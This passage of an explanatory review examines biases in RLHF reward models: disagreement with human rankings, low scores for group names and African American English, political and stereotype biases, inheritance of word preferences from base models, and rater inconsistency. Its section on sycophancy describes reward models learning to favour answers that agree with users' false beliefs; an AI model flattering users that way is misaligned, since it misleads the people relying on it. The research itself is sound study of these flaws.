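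The same experiment tested whether training increased the models' preference for predictable writing when they acted as judges. When the researchers asked which of two stories was better, no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable one rose by as much as one percentage point, though the data do not rule out a rise of about five points on the pairs that differed most. The test used language-model judges rather than reward models, so the result does not contradict the preference for typical text found in human ratings. It shows that a model's writing can become more predictable without a matching change in its judgements.

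Nik Khah and Bahreini also tried and failed to produce stories that differed in predictability but not in quality. Raising the randomness of the writing made the stories less predictable, but some stopped making sense. When they read eight pairs blind, they preferred the more predictable story six times. Raters who favour typical text may therefore often be favouring text that makes sense, which is the main difficulty in interpreting the HelpSteer result.

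Other papers differ on how general the uniformity is and where it comes from. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces it to training models to follow instructions. When prompts called for an even spread over several options, more than 94% of the replies gave the same option. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models produce answers more varied than the target on some datasets.

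Zhang and colleagues found that users can recover much of the variety by asking differently. Asking a chatbot for several answers, with a probability for each, increased diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. For jokes, most of the gain came from asking for a list. The average diversity score was 30.0 for single requests, 58.8 for a plain list and 62.5 for a list with probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that adding probabilities worked about as well as asking for all the answers at once, or worse. Because these prompts work, we know that training had not erased the less typical answers, but they would work equally well whether raters, instruction tuning or the reward model had made those answers rare.

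## How do the rankings compare with people's, and which groups do they mark down?

A reward model should predict what people prefer, so its ranking of answers should resemble theirs. Christian and colleagues tested this with data from EloEverything, the website that supplied the list of about 7,500 items on which their ten reward models disagreed. Visitors see two entries from Wikipedia, each with a picture, and are asked "Which do you rank higher?" They can skip a pair or ask for more information.

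The site had collected 1,805,124 of these comparisons from 12,515 users by January 10, 2025. It turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system developed for chess, in which an item gains more points when it is chosen over a highly rated item than over a low-rated one. Elo ratings connect scores to choices by the same formula as the Bradley-Terry model, on a different scale. The site's ratings and a reward model's scores therefore summarize many choices between pairs in the same way.

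For the reward models, the researchers used the question "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" and converted all the scores and ratings to ranks. This table shows the average agreement, measured by Kendall's tau, and the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order if ties are ignored:

| Comparison | Average tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Two reward models, all items | 0.55 | 78% |
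| People and a reward model, all items | 0.29 | 65% |
| People and a reward model, people's top 100 | 0.19 | 60% |
| People and a reward model, people's bottom 100 | 0.08 | 54% |

Agreement with people's rankings ranged from 0.22 for the worst model to 0.39 for the best, which means the models ordered 61% to 70% of pairs the same way people did. Guessing would give 50%. The reward models agreed with each other much more than with people, so they differ from people in some of the same ways. A developer who checks one reward model against another would miss those shared differences.

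A higher rank on the RewardBench leaderboard did not mean closer agreement with the voters. QRM-Gemma-2-27B, the top-ranked of the ten models, had the lowest correlation with the human ranking (0.29 on a different measure, Spearman's correlation). GRM-Llama3.2-3B, the small model that ranks "freedom" first, had the highest, at 0.54. The other eight were between 0.33 and 0.40.

Agreement within the top or bottom 100 is bound to be lower than over the whole list, because the items there are closer together. Agreement also differs between the top and the bottom. People ranked "The Holocaust" last, but most of the models placed it substantially higher. Christian and colleagues connect this with their finding that reward models distinguish good answers more finely than bad ones. The two tasks also differ here. Voters on the site sometimes have to choose between two terrible things, while the reward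 models judged answers to a question about the greatest thing, and "Nazi Germany" and "The Holocaust" are equally useless answers to that question.

### The largest disagreements

The voters' top five were "Universe", "Water", "Information", "Knowledge" and "Love". The reward models favoured feelings and personal qualities, such as "Unconditional love", "Imagination" and "Happiness". These are some of the items on which the models fell furthest below the voters, with ranks rounded to whole numbers:

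| Item | People's rank | Models' average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Gravity | 7 | 320 |
| Breathing | 17 | 321 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Technology | 48 | 634 |
| Sex | 70 | 2,023 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

Some of these gaps are smaller than they look. "Universe", at rank 320, is still in the top 5% of the models' list, and three of the models' top-ranked items, "Unconditional love", "Imagination" and "Compassion", were also in the voters' top 100. Christian and colleagues suggest that reward models undervalue things like gravity and breathing because they learn about value only from text, without a body or senses. But the gaps could also arise because the voters saw a picture of each item, or because a website that covers all of Wikipedia may attract people who like science and technology.

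The gaps for sexual terms and for "Black people" are much larger. Of the ten items that fell furthest in the models' rankings compared with the voters', nine are sexual acts, body parts or related terms, and the tenth is "Black people". The items that rose furthest are mostly performers and public figures, such as the band BTS and the footballer Johan Cruyff.

### What the comparison can support

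The voters are a poor sample of people in general. They were anonymous, chose to visit the site, and had no particular reason to answer seriously. Some items also have very few votes. "Evolution" had appeared in 3,195 pairings, but the rapper Mac Miller had appeared in only six, so his rank is mostly chance. A tau of 0.29 could therefore reflect noise and unusual voters as well as errors by the reward models.

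People and the models were also given different questions. A visitor who prefers "Sex" to "Bike lane" doesn't necessarily think sex is the greatest thing ever. Christian and colleagues also ran the comparison with their original question, which asked for a one-word answer, and with one about what humans most prefer, but neither matches a choice between two pictures.

On average, the models ranked "Black people" below seven-eighths of the list, a result that doesn't depend on how people voted. The low rank could reflect a penalty for this group in particular or for naming any race at all. "Black people" is an odd reply to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept ever, and a careful judge might mark down any answer that singles out one race as the greatest. Comparing its rank with those of "White people" and other group names as answers to the same question would help distinguish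 the two explanations, but the researchers give no such comparison in discussing the result.

### Group names at the bottom of the vocabulary

The exhaustive token search produced similar results with single words. For the "greatest thing" question, GRM-Llama3.2-3B gives "homosexuals" −11.31, lower than all but one of the roughly 128,000 tokens it can score, the exception being a piece of program code. It gives "raping" −10.69, and the gap implies that 65% of people would choose "raping" over "homosexuals" as the greatest thing ever. In GRM-Gemma2-2B, "blacks" scores −9.25, level with "pathologist" and just above "killers".

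The form of these words may explain part of their scores. Many people now consider "blacks" and "homosexuals" dated or rude as nouns, and hostile writers use them more than friendly ones do. A low score for "blacks" is therefore weaker evidence of how a model rates the group than a low score for the neutral phrase "Black people" would be. Also, each of these two examples comes from a single small model, while the EloEverything result is an average over ten models.

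The researchers searched for the two-token answers that GRM-Gemma2-2B scores lowest. The word "Jews", attached to a fragment of code, came up for both the "greatest" question (−11.16) and the "worst" question (−11.92). A very low score is correct for "worst", because the answer would be antisemitic. That reasoning doesn't apply to "greatest", so the two results together suggest that the word lowers the score whatever the question is. Christian and colleagues call this linguistic erasure, meaning that a system avoids mentioning a group altogether. The evidence is thin, because it comes from a few searches on one model and the attached code would have lowered the scores by itself.

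### Is harmlessness training responsible?

Christian and colleagues propose that names of minority groups occur disproportionately in the unsafe answers that raters reject. Training could turn this imbalance into a penalty, just as it can produce a reward for long answers when raters' preferred answers tend to be longer. If raters rejected the answer containing a group's name in 80% of comparisons because it was otherwise abusive, a reward model that could detect only the name would score that answer 1.39 points lower. It would apply the same penalty to a friendly sentence about the group. The researchers point to a known parallel in hate-speech detection, where classifiers flag harmless sentences for containing words such as "Muslim" or "mosque".

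They offer a similar explanation for the sexual terms, which are appropriate in a biology lesson but not in many other conversations. A single score for a short answer without context can't reflect that difference, so a reward model trained to avoid harm may score these terms low everywhere.

This hypothesis is plausible, but the study did not test it. A test would require counting group names in chosen and rejected answers, then training reward models with and without the harmlessness pairs. The researchers did compare the reward models with Google's Gemma language models, whose combined ranking for "best" and "worst" had no taboo or toxic words at the bottom, unlike the reward models' rankings. That fits the idea that preference training causes the penalty. But the bottom of a language model's ranking is mostly scraps of code and foreign words that it would never write as a reply, so few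 other words could appear there.

### Answers that begin with "I am a woman"

Other researchers have used full sentences to test how reward models treat social groups. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) added a short statement such as "I am a woman." or "I am black." to the beginning of an answer and left the rest unchanged. If the statement did not affect the reward model's scores, two copies of an answer with different statements would each beat the other half the time.

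They trained the reward models themselves, mostly on Reddit posts asking for advice, counting the reply with more upvotes as the preferred one. Their models read both replies together, unlike standard reward models, which score one answer at a time. For a model built on Llama 2 and trained on a legal advice forum, the copy with "I am a woman." beat the copy with no statement 98.8% of the time and beat "I am a man." 90% of the time. "I am black." beat "I am white." 79% of the time.

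The statements also made the model worse at recognising the better reply, which it normally did 79% of the time. Adding "I am a woman." to the worse reply alone lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, and adding "I am black." lowered it by 15. On replies from a forum about workplace questions, a model's accuracy fell to 47%, below chance, when the better reply began with "I am a man." and the worse one with "I am a woman."

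Much of this effect may have little to do with gender or race. "I am a man." also scored higher than no statement 93% of the time, so a model trained on Reddit seems to reward any personal introduction. The differences between groups are in addition to this general effect.

The direction changed with the training data. Models trained on dialogues with machine-written replies from the AI company Anthropic scored answers highest when no gender was stated, lower with "I am a woman." and lowest with "I am a man." The results for race were noisier, but "I am black." tended to come last, whereas it had come first in the models trained on Reddit. The effect on accuracy averaged about 10% for the full Anthropic dataset and was much smaller for the harmlessness part. If harmlessness labels were the main source of racial penalties, one would expect a larger effect in that part. This result therefore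 counts somewhat against the Oxford hypothesis, although claiming to belong to a group is different from naming one.

Kumar and colleagues also asked the base models directly which reply was better, before any preference training. Each model favoured different groups. For example, Flan-T5-Large favoured "white" over "hispanic", and Falcon-7B did the reverse. After training on the Reddit data, all the models favoured "woman" and "black". The researchers conclude that this bias comes mainly from the preference data.

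### The same answer in African American English

A writer's dialect can reveal their background even if they never state it. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) studied African American Language, also called African American English, which has its own rules of grammar and pronunciation. They removed the programming questions from RewardBench, which left 1,843 examples. They then rewrote the prompts and answers in the dialect, using translation rules that its speakers had checked, and scored both versions with 17 reward models.

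All 17 models were less accurate on the rewritten examples, by an average of four percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one example, a user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. One model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that gave the PIN in mainstream English, but it scored the refusal lower when the prompt and both answers were in the dialect.

All 17 models also gave the mainstream version of an answer a higher average score than its translation into the dialect, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. This held even when the user's prompt was in the dialect, so training with these scores would push a chatbot to reply in mainstream English. Not everyone would object to that, and Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect found a chatbot less trustworthy and less suited to its role when it used the dialect than when it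 used standard English.

The main weakness is the translation. In an earlier check of the pronunciation rules, speakers rated the results 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. Reward models may therefore be penalising awkward text as well as dialect. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, nine models scored the African American version significantly higher, six scored the mainstream version significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. Those texts were mostly tweets, scored without a prompt, so they are unlike a reward model's usual input. The evidence that the models are less accurate on the dialect is stronger than the evidence that they generally score it lower, but the accuracy finding also needs a test with natural conversations written by people.

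### Political opinions

In an older study, *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on datasets meant to teach truthfulness and found that the models tended to favour left-leaning views. Existing open reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences, had a similar bias, which was greater in larger models. Communications of the ACM identifies these open models as RAFT, OpenAssistant and UltraRM, all now more than two years old. The result from the truthfulness data is more surprising, because factual labels seem to leave less room for politics than people's preferences do. Fulay and colleagues take it as a reason to question both what such datasets represent and how models learn from them.

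More recent evidence comes from finished chatbots. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports on a 2026 *Washington Post* test in which most of six leading chatbots leaned left, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of cases. The critique *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* objects that the test limited answers to 30 words, which few real users do. Even without that limit, such a test wouldn't show what a chatbot's reward model rewards, because the chatbot's slant can come from any stage of training.

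*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared reward models' opinions on controversial topics with those of different demographic groups. The models matched several groups poorly and could systematically reward harmful stereotypes. Prompts that asked for a particular group's perspective were not enough to correct this.

### Stereotypes about race, religion, gender and jobs

In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), first posted as *Misaligned by Reward*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez ran the broadest test of stereotypes, evaluating 27 models, five of them in depth. One of their datasets, StereoSet, gives a sentence such as "My professor is a Hispanic man" and two ways to continue it. The stereotypical continuation says he came to the country illegally, and the other says he is a legal citizen. A model that ignored stereotypes would score the stereotypical continuation higher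 about half the time.

One of the five is Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, which was also in the Oxford study. Its overall result looks almost neutral, but the categories differ:

| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Stereotype scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2,123 | 51% |
| Gender | 242 | 64% |
| Profession | 827 | 58% |
| Race | 976 | 43% |
| Religion | 78 | 40% |

Of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and 12 significantly favoured stereotypes about professions. None significantly favoured the opposite in either category. For race, seven models favoured the stereotype and seven avoided it. The seven that avoided it had the highest RewardBench scores among the models with a published score.

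When the alternative to a stereotype was an unrelated sentence, such as one about a bruised knee, four of the five models scored the stereotype higher in 87 to 95% of pairs, since it at least followed from the context. The fifth, InternLM2-7B, scored the unrelated sentence higher in 56% of pairs. This resembles the erasure Christian and colleagues describe, because avoiding a sensitive answer meant favouring an irrelevant one. However, when Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an instruction to continue the text, InternLM2-7B favoured the relevant sentence by a wide margin, like the others. It also switched from avoiding stereotypes overall to slightly favouring them.

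Results for gender depended on the test as well. A second dataset, WinoGender, changes only a pronoun, as in "The technician told the customer that he could pay with cash". The Skywork model scored the male version higher than the female one in 73% of pairs, while another model, Eurus-RM-7B, favoured the female version in 65%. ArmoRM, also one of the Oxford ten, was almost perfectly balanced. But on StereoSet it favoured gender stereotypes in about two-thirds of pairs, more than any of the other four models.

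### Why the tests point in different directions

All these studies found that a cue about a social group can change a score even when the cue has no bearing on the quality of the answer, but they differ on which groups gain. "Black people" ranks near the bottom as an answer to the "greatest" question. "I am black." raises scores after training on Reddit but lowers them after training on Anthropic's data. The best-performing models tend to reject racial stereotypes.

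Some of these results are compatible. A reward model that gives low scores to anything sensitive about race would mark down both "Black people" as a one-line answer and a racist remark about a professor, so it would look biased on the first test and fair on the second. Gender may follow a different pattern because words like "she" and "nurse" appear constantly in harmless text, so a model would not learn from rejected answers to avoid them. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would account for the split between race and gender on StereoSet. It would also mean that a low score for a group's name doesn't imply good protection against prejudice. On a separate test of safe and unsafe answers by Ghazaryan and Dönmez, four of the five models made more mistakes on discrimination than on any other category.

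The studies also differ on where the biases come from. Kumar and colleagues found that different base models had the same preferences after training on the same data. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that models with higher RewardBench scores avoided racial and religious stereotypes more, but not when they compared only models from the same base-model family. Family predicted this avoidance better than the benchmark score did. However, they compared models that other developers had already trained, and models in one family often share preference data as well as a base model, so their comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

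## Where do the word preferences come from?

In their 2026 follow-up, Christian and colleagues separated the influence of the base model from that of the preference data by training reward models on different bases with the same data. They also re-examined the ten reward models from 2025 to check whether the contrast between "freedom" and "love" held beyond two small models and one question, and looked for the same contrast in the underlying language models. They found that the base model has a lasting effect on the rankings, though a less clear-cut one than the two words suggest.

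### Achievement words and relationship words

In 2025 the researchers judged by eye that one list of top words looked individualistic and the other interdependent. For the follow-up they used word lists that psychologists had compiled and tested. One of these lists covers two broad dimensions of human motivation. Agency is about achieving individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion is about forming and keeping relationships ("love", "family", "friendship"). Many entries are stems, such as "achiev" for "achieve" and "achievement". Completing them automatically would have turned "win" into "winter", so the researchers wrote out the plausible completions by hand.

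They then had the ten reward models score the nouns on this list as answers to 54 questions, half about the best thing there is and half about the worst. For the "best" questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. For the "worst" questions, both differences reversed.

The effect size, Cohen's d, was 0.40 to 0.43, so the two families' average ranks differed by about 0.4 standard deviations. If both sets of ranks were bell-shaped and equally spread, a random rank from the favoured family would beat one from the other family about 61% of the time. The families' preferences differ on average, but their ranks overlap a great deal.

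The top of the ranking, which matters most for training, shows a similar lean. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens that both vocabularies contain, the Gemma-based models had on average 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.67 and 2.33. So the Llama-based models also favour communion over agency, but less strongly than the Gemma-based ones.

A second list covers five areas of morality. This table shows which family ranked each kind of word higher:

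| Words about | As the best thing | As the worst thing |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Llama | Gemma |
| Communion | Gemma | Llama |
| Care | Gemma | Llama |
| Authority | Llama | Llama |
| Loyalty | Gemma | Gemma |
| Sanctity | Gemma | Gemma |
| Fairness | Llama | No clear difference |

A model that values authority should rank authority words high when asked for the best thing and low when asked for the worst. Llama-based models ranked them higher than Gemma-based models did in both cases, which looks more like a general tendency to rank such words high for any question than like a value. Gemma-based models showed the same pattern with loyalty and sanctity words. The evidence for a difference in values is therefore good for agency, communion and care, but weak for the four kinds of word in the table whose rankings did not clearly reverse between the two questions.

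### The split in the base models

If the reward models inherited this lean, it should also appear in the language models they were built from. Christian and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B the same 54 questions and recorded the probability that each model gave to each of 82 nouns from the agency and communion list. They used only lowercase nouns that are single tokens in both models' vocabularies.

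Llama ranked the agency nouns higher as the best thing, while Gemma ranked the communion nouns higher, and the pattern reversed for the worst thing. The pretrained versions, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, showed the same pattern (p < .001 for both versions). This difference therefore exists before anyone trains the models on human preferences.

This is the most direct evidence that the difference begins in pretraining, but it doesn't show what in pretraining causes it. Google and Meta used different text, vocabularies and training methods, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

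### The reward that would turn Gemma into Llama

A list of 82 nouns can only reveal differences in those nouns. To search the whole shared vocabulary, the researchers turned to the implicit reward between two language models, here the reward that would ideally turn Gemma into Llama. To keep junk tokens from dominating the ranking, they weighted each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which gives the mixture-weighted log-ratio:

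½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

Here p is Gemma's probability for a token and q is Llama's. If Gemma answers with a certain word 60% of the time and Llama 10% of the time, the word's score is 0.35 × −1.79 = −0.63. The weighted score measures which differences a user would be likely to see, but it is no longer the reward that would turn one model into the other.

In the researchers' test on a Gemma model trained to favour words about authority, this score's advantage over seven alternatives was smaller than their main text suggests. They report in the appendix that weighting by q alone recovered the planted words equally well. They preferred the mixture because swapping the two models only flips the score's sign. In the example, the swap changes −0.63 to 0.63, while weighting by q alone gives −0.18 in one direction and 1.08 in the other.

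For the question about the greatest thing ever, these tokens had some of the most extreme scores out of 85,517:

| Llama 3.2 3B favours | Score | Gemma 2 2B favours | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 0.504 | a pair of asterisks | −0.506 |
| That | 0.295 | Love | −0.386 |
| Un | 0.143 | Hope | −0.048 |
| Cur | 0.075 | Life | −0.039 |
| Friend | 0.061 | Connection | −0.026 |

"Freedom" comes first, and "Love" comes second to last, just before the asterisks Gemma uses to start bold text. Nobody chose these words in advance, which makes the result more convincing than the word-list test. But the contrast is less clear below the first line. A language model's first token is often only the start of its answer, so "Cur" may begin "curiosity", and "Friend" may begin "friendship", which would be a communion word on Llama's side.

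Christian and colleagues repeated the comparison for every pairing of three Gemma 2 models with seven Llama 3 models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters. In all 21 pairs, "Freedom" scored above "Love", and "Love" was one of the two lowest-scoring tokens. "Freedom" was among the highest in 17 pairs. The results aren't independent, since each model appears in several pairs, but they rule out the possibility that the pattern was an accident of two small models.

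The gap between the two words also grew with model size, with one exception. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the effect gets stronger in larger models, but part of the growth may come from how the score is calculated. When Llama 3.2 3B is compared with progressively larger Gemma models, the score for "Freedom" rises from 0.50 to 0.83 to 1.29. Llama's probabilities are the same each time, so the rise must come from Gemma giving the word lower probabilities. If Llama says "Freedom" 30% of the time and Gemma's probability falls from 1% to 0.01%, the score rises from 0.53 to 1.20, even though few users would notice the change in Gemma.

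### Identical data, different base models

This doesn't prove that a reward model keeps the lean after it learns from people's choices, so the researchers trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, with the same preference pairs, the same settings and the usual Bradley-Terry loss. They used two datasets with no pairs in common: about 77,000 pairs from Skywork, and samples of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a larger collection called Unified Feedback. Every 1,000 steps, they saved a copy of each Skywork-trained model and scored the whole vocabulary again.

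The gap between the two models was widest at the first saved copy, after about 16,000 comparisons. It narrowed over the next few copies as each model moved towards the other. The Gemma-based model raised agency words such as "choice" and lowered "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model raised "families" and "marriages" and lowered "accuracy" and "decision". The movement stopped about a third of the way through training, before the gap had closed.

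Training longer on the same pairs therefore didn't help, but training on more pairs left a smaller gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models. Closing the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs. Which dataset the pairs came from made little difference.

Models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based ones, and their gap with the others did not narrow during training on the Skywork data, even after 106,000 pairs. The figure of 100,000 therefore applies only to two base models and one contrast, and developers can't treat it as a safe amount in general.

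GRM-Gemma2-2B and GRM-Llama3.2-3B, the two models whose top words were "LOVE" and "freedom", had the largest training set in the comparison, with more than 630,000 pairs, yet they still show a wide gap. However, their developer used an unusual design that keeps the base model's output layer next to the new scoring head. A second term in the loss trains the models to remain able to generate text, which is meant to stop the hidden representations from drifting too far during preference training. Christian and colleagues suggest that this may also preserve the base model's biases, though they did not test it. If they are right, the design is likely to have exaggerated the contrast between these two models, which are its best-known example.

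The top words of the newly trained models support that suspicion. After the full Skywork run, the Gemma-based model's top five tokens were two spellings each of "Wonder" and "sonder", followed by "Possibility". The Llama-based model's were "groot" (Dutch for "great"), "LOVE", ".SUCCESS", "LIFE" and "imagination". Neither list includes "freedom", and "LOVE" appears on the Llama-based model's list. The Qwen-based model leans towards communion, but its top token was "ERCHANTABILITY", a fragment of a word from software licences. The inherited difference appears in the typical rank of many words, but it poorly predicts which word will rank first.

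### How much the experiment establishes

Because the data and settings were held fixed, only the starting model can explain why the two families ended up with different word preferences. This is much stronger evidence for inheritance than the 2025 regression, where the effect of the base model was borderline, but the experiment leaves several questions open.

The newly trained models had only 2 or 3 billion parameters, and the researchers tracked two dimensions of value during training. They trained one model for each point in their comparison of dataset sizes, so some of the variation between sizes could be due to chance. They also used low-rank adaptation, which saves computing resources by freezing the base model's parameters and training a small set of added ones. Training every parameter might erase more of the base model's influence, or erase it with less data.

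The training runs also don't quite support the word "pretraining" in the study's title. All of them began from instruction-tuned models, which Google, Meta and Alibaba had already trained further after pretraining. The runs therefore show that a reward model inherits from its earlier training as a whole. The evidence that the lean goes back to pretraining itself comes from the probabilities of the pretrained Gemma and Llama models, and nobody in the study trained a reward model directly from those.

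The study also does not show how the inheritance works. The preferences could plausibly pass through the base model's hidden representations, which Razin and colleagues found affect the scores of unfamiliar answers. Preference pairs rarely compare "freedom" with "love" as complete replies, so this influence could be large. Christian and colleagues leave finding the mechanism to later work.

### Do trained language models keep the mark as well?

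In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, a separate group, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), found a similar pattern in the policies produced by preference training. They used a test from research on human politeness. A friend has baked a cake and asks how it was. The speaker thinks it deserves, say, one star out of five, and has to pick from eight replies: four descriptions and their negations, such as "not amazing". The researchers used many such choices to estimate how much weight a model gives to being informative, to being kind, and to how it comes across.

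Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were each trained on two preference datasets with two algorithms, DPO and PPO, giving eight combinations. Most of the change happened in the first quarter of training. As expected, UltraFeedback, which emphasises truthfulness and following instructions, made both models more informative than Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset did. But Qwen gave more weight to information than Llama throughout, and the two did not converge.

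There is one exception in Murthy and colleagues' estimates of the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project, where 1 means all honesty. Under DPO, Qwen moved to almost 1 and Llama stayed lower. Under PPO, all four combinations of model and dataset ended near 0.7. The PPO runs all used the same reward model, ArmoRM, so a shared reward may make different base models more alike on some measures. A single epoch of training on two models is too little evidence to be sure.

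Both studies found that the base model has a lasting influence, but they don't describe the same trait. In the politeness test, Qwen gave somewhat less weight to kindness than Llama. In the word rankings, Qwen-based reward models ranked relationship words higher than Llama-based ones did. The results may differ because the studies used Qwen models of different sizes, or because reward models behave differently from policies. It may also be that neither test measures a general character. In any case, a ranking of nouns isn't enough to conclude that one company's models are warm and another's are ambitious.

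A reward model's scores can also correlate with the preferences of language models it was not built from. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured whether a reward rises or falls when an answer is more typical of one language model than of others. It found such correlations both in leading reward models and in an older, weaker one. This could partly explain why RLHF tends to work better when the reward model and the policy are built from the same base model.

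### What the raters bring

The base model explains differences between reward models, but less of what they share. Seven of the ten models in the 2025 study ranked "LOVE" first, including models from both families. Some of this shared preference may come from text that both base models learned from. The other obvious source is the people who labelled the answers.

Raters seem to slightly prefer warm answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) compared chosen and rejected answers in human preference data and found that the chosen ones had a slightly more joyful and loving tone, while the rejected ones had a slightly angrier one. Chosen answers were also modestly longer. None of these features predicted people's choices well by itself.

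Human raters bring some preferences of their own, and training strengthens them. Length is the best-documented case. Lamparth and colleagues cite an analysis in which always choosing the longer answer matched 57.1% of human choices on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots, and 57.7% in PRISM, an international dataset. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) varied several such features one at a time and found that the model's preference differed from most people's in 39.4% of comparisons.

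People also prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, and according to research that Lamparth and colleagues cite, this match is among the best predictors of which answer they choose. Shapira and colleagues worked out when the learned reward picks up this preference. They consider pairs in which one answer agrees with a user's false belief and the other corrects it, and average the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer across all such pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model fits people's choices, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when this average is positive. If the fit is imperfect, the same holds as long as the raters' bias is large enough compared with the error.

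Because the rule averages log-odds, the reward can favour the kind of answer that loses most pairs. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing would be outrageous. The log-odds are 0.41 for each of the nine pairs and −4.60 for the tenth, so the average is −0.09. The reward then slightly favours correction, although raters usually choose agreement in nine of the ten pairs.

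Shapira and colleagues offer two reasons why raters might favour agreement. An agreeing answer can feel kinder, even to a rater who knows that the user is wrong, or the rater may hold the same mistaken belief. Based on the second reason, they predict that reward models will be more sycophantic when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers. They have not tested this, but a developer could do so cheaply by having a second group of raters judge the same answers.

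### Raters who contradict themselves

Some labels may not express a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had rated the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. In PRISM, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in about 20% of such pairs. One rater scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset about harmful requests, the share was 36%, although those requests were similar rather than identical. One rater scored a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 for harm and a reworded version at 0.

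Ghafouri and colleagues argue that such errors don't cancel out in a large dataset, as random ones would, because the less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters also gave lower harm ratings, by 13 points on average. This is why removing the least consistent raters changed so many of the majority verdicts. The scale may account for part of the link, though. Someone who rates nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so strict raters will look steadier than lenient ones even if they pay no more attention. The researchers also found that age, politics and personality hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so developers can't easily screen such raters out beforehand.

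### Could working conditions shift the labels?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that a rater's state while working is a further source of bias. They hypothesize that people under prolonged strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. The paper presents the idea, some arithmetic and a plan for testing it, but no data from raters.

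Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not solve the problem. Suppose 20% of labels come from raters under strain, and strain raises their chance of choosing the more comforting answer by 15 percentage points. Across all labels, the chance rises by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%, however many raters there are. The reward gap for that pair then grows by 0.12, which multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by 1.13 at β = 1 and by 3.3 at β = 0.1. More raters may not add much information either, because the judgements of people with the same employer, schedule and material may shift together. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and their judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much evidence as 48 independent raters.

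These inputs are invented for illustration. Good evidence shows that data workers suffer psychological strain, but most of that evidence comes from content moderation, where people look at violent and abusive material all day. It is unknown whether the people who compare chatbot answers work under similar strain, and whether it changes their choices.

The paper makes five predictions. The first is that raters' preference for unconditional support should grow with their exposure to distressing content. The other four are about finished models. For example, these models should offer distressed users more reassurance and less practical advice, but answer neutral questions as usual. Only the first prediction tests the raters directly, and it requires records that AI companies keep private. The planned pilot will compare three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an open model, on 200 prompts. It can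 show whether the proposed measures of emotional style are reliable, but it can't link that style to tired or distressed people, because GPT-4o rated the newly generated answer pairs in Tulu's preference training.

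## Do reward models also misjudge full-length answers?

Researchers can't score every full-length answer as Christian and colleagues scored every token, so they use counterfactual tests of one feature at a time. They change that feature in an answer, keep the facts and conclusion the same, and score both versions. If a correct solution scores lower after someone pads it with filler, the filler caused the drop, because nothing else changed. Ordinary preference data can't show whether a reward model is biased by length, because longer answers often contain more information, which may justify a higher score.

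### Changing one feature and nothing else

Kumar and colleagues could test a feature simply by putting "I am a woman." in front of an answer. Making an answer vaguer or more technical requires rewriting it, and the language model that rewrites it may also fix typos or clumsy sentences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* therefore uses a language model to add the feature to the original answer, then to remove it from the rewritten version. The test compares the two rewrites, so any incidental improvements are present in both. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, used rewriting models from three companies and trusted an effect only if it held for at least two of them.

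Some studies report how often the version with the feature scores higher, and others report the average gap between the scores. A win rate near 100% shows that a reward model prefers the feature consistently, but not how strongly. For example, suppose 55% of people prefer an answer with its key terms in bold. A reward model that learned this perfectly would score the bold version 0.20 points higher every time, so bold would win 100% of the comparisons. The average gap does measure strength, because the Bradley-Terry rule converts it into the predicted share of people who prefer the version with the feature.

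### Five reward models and their weak points

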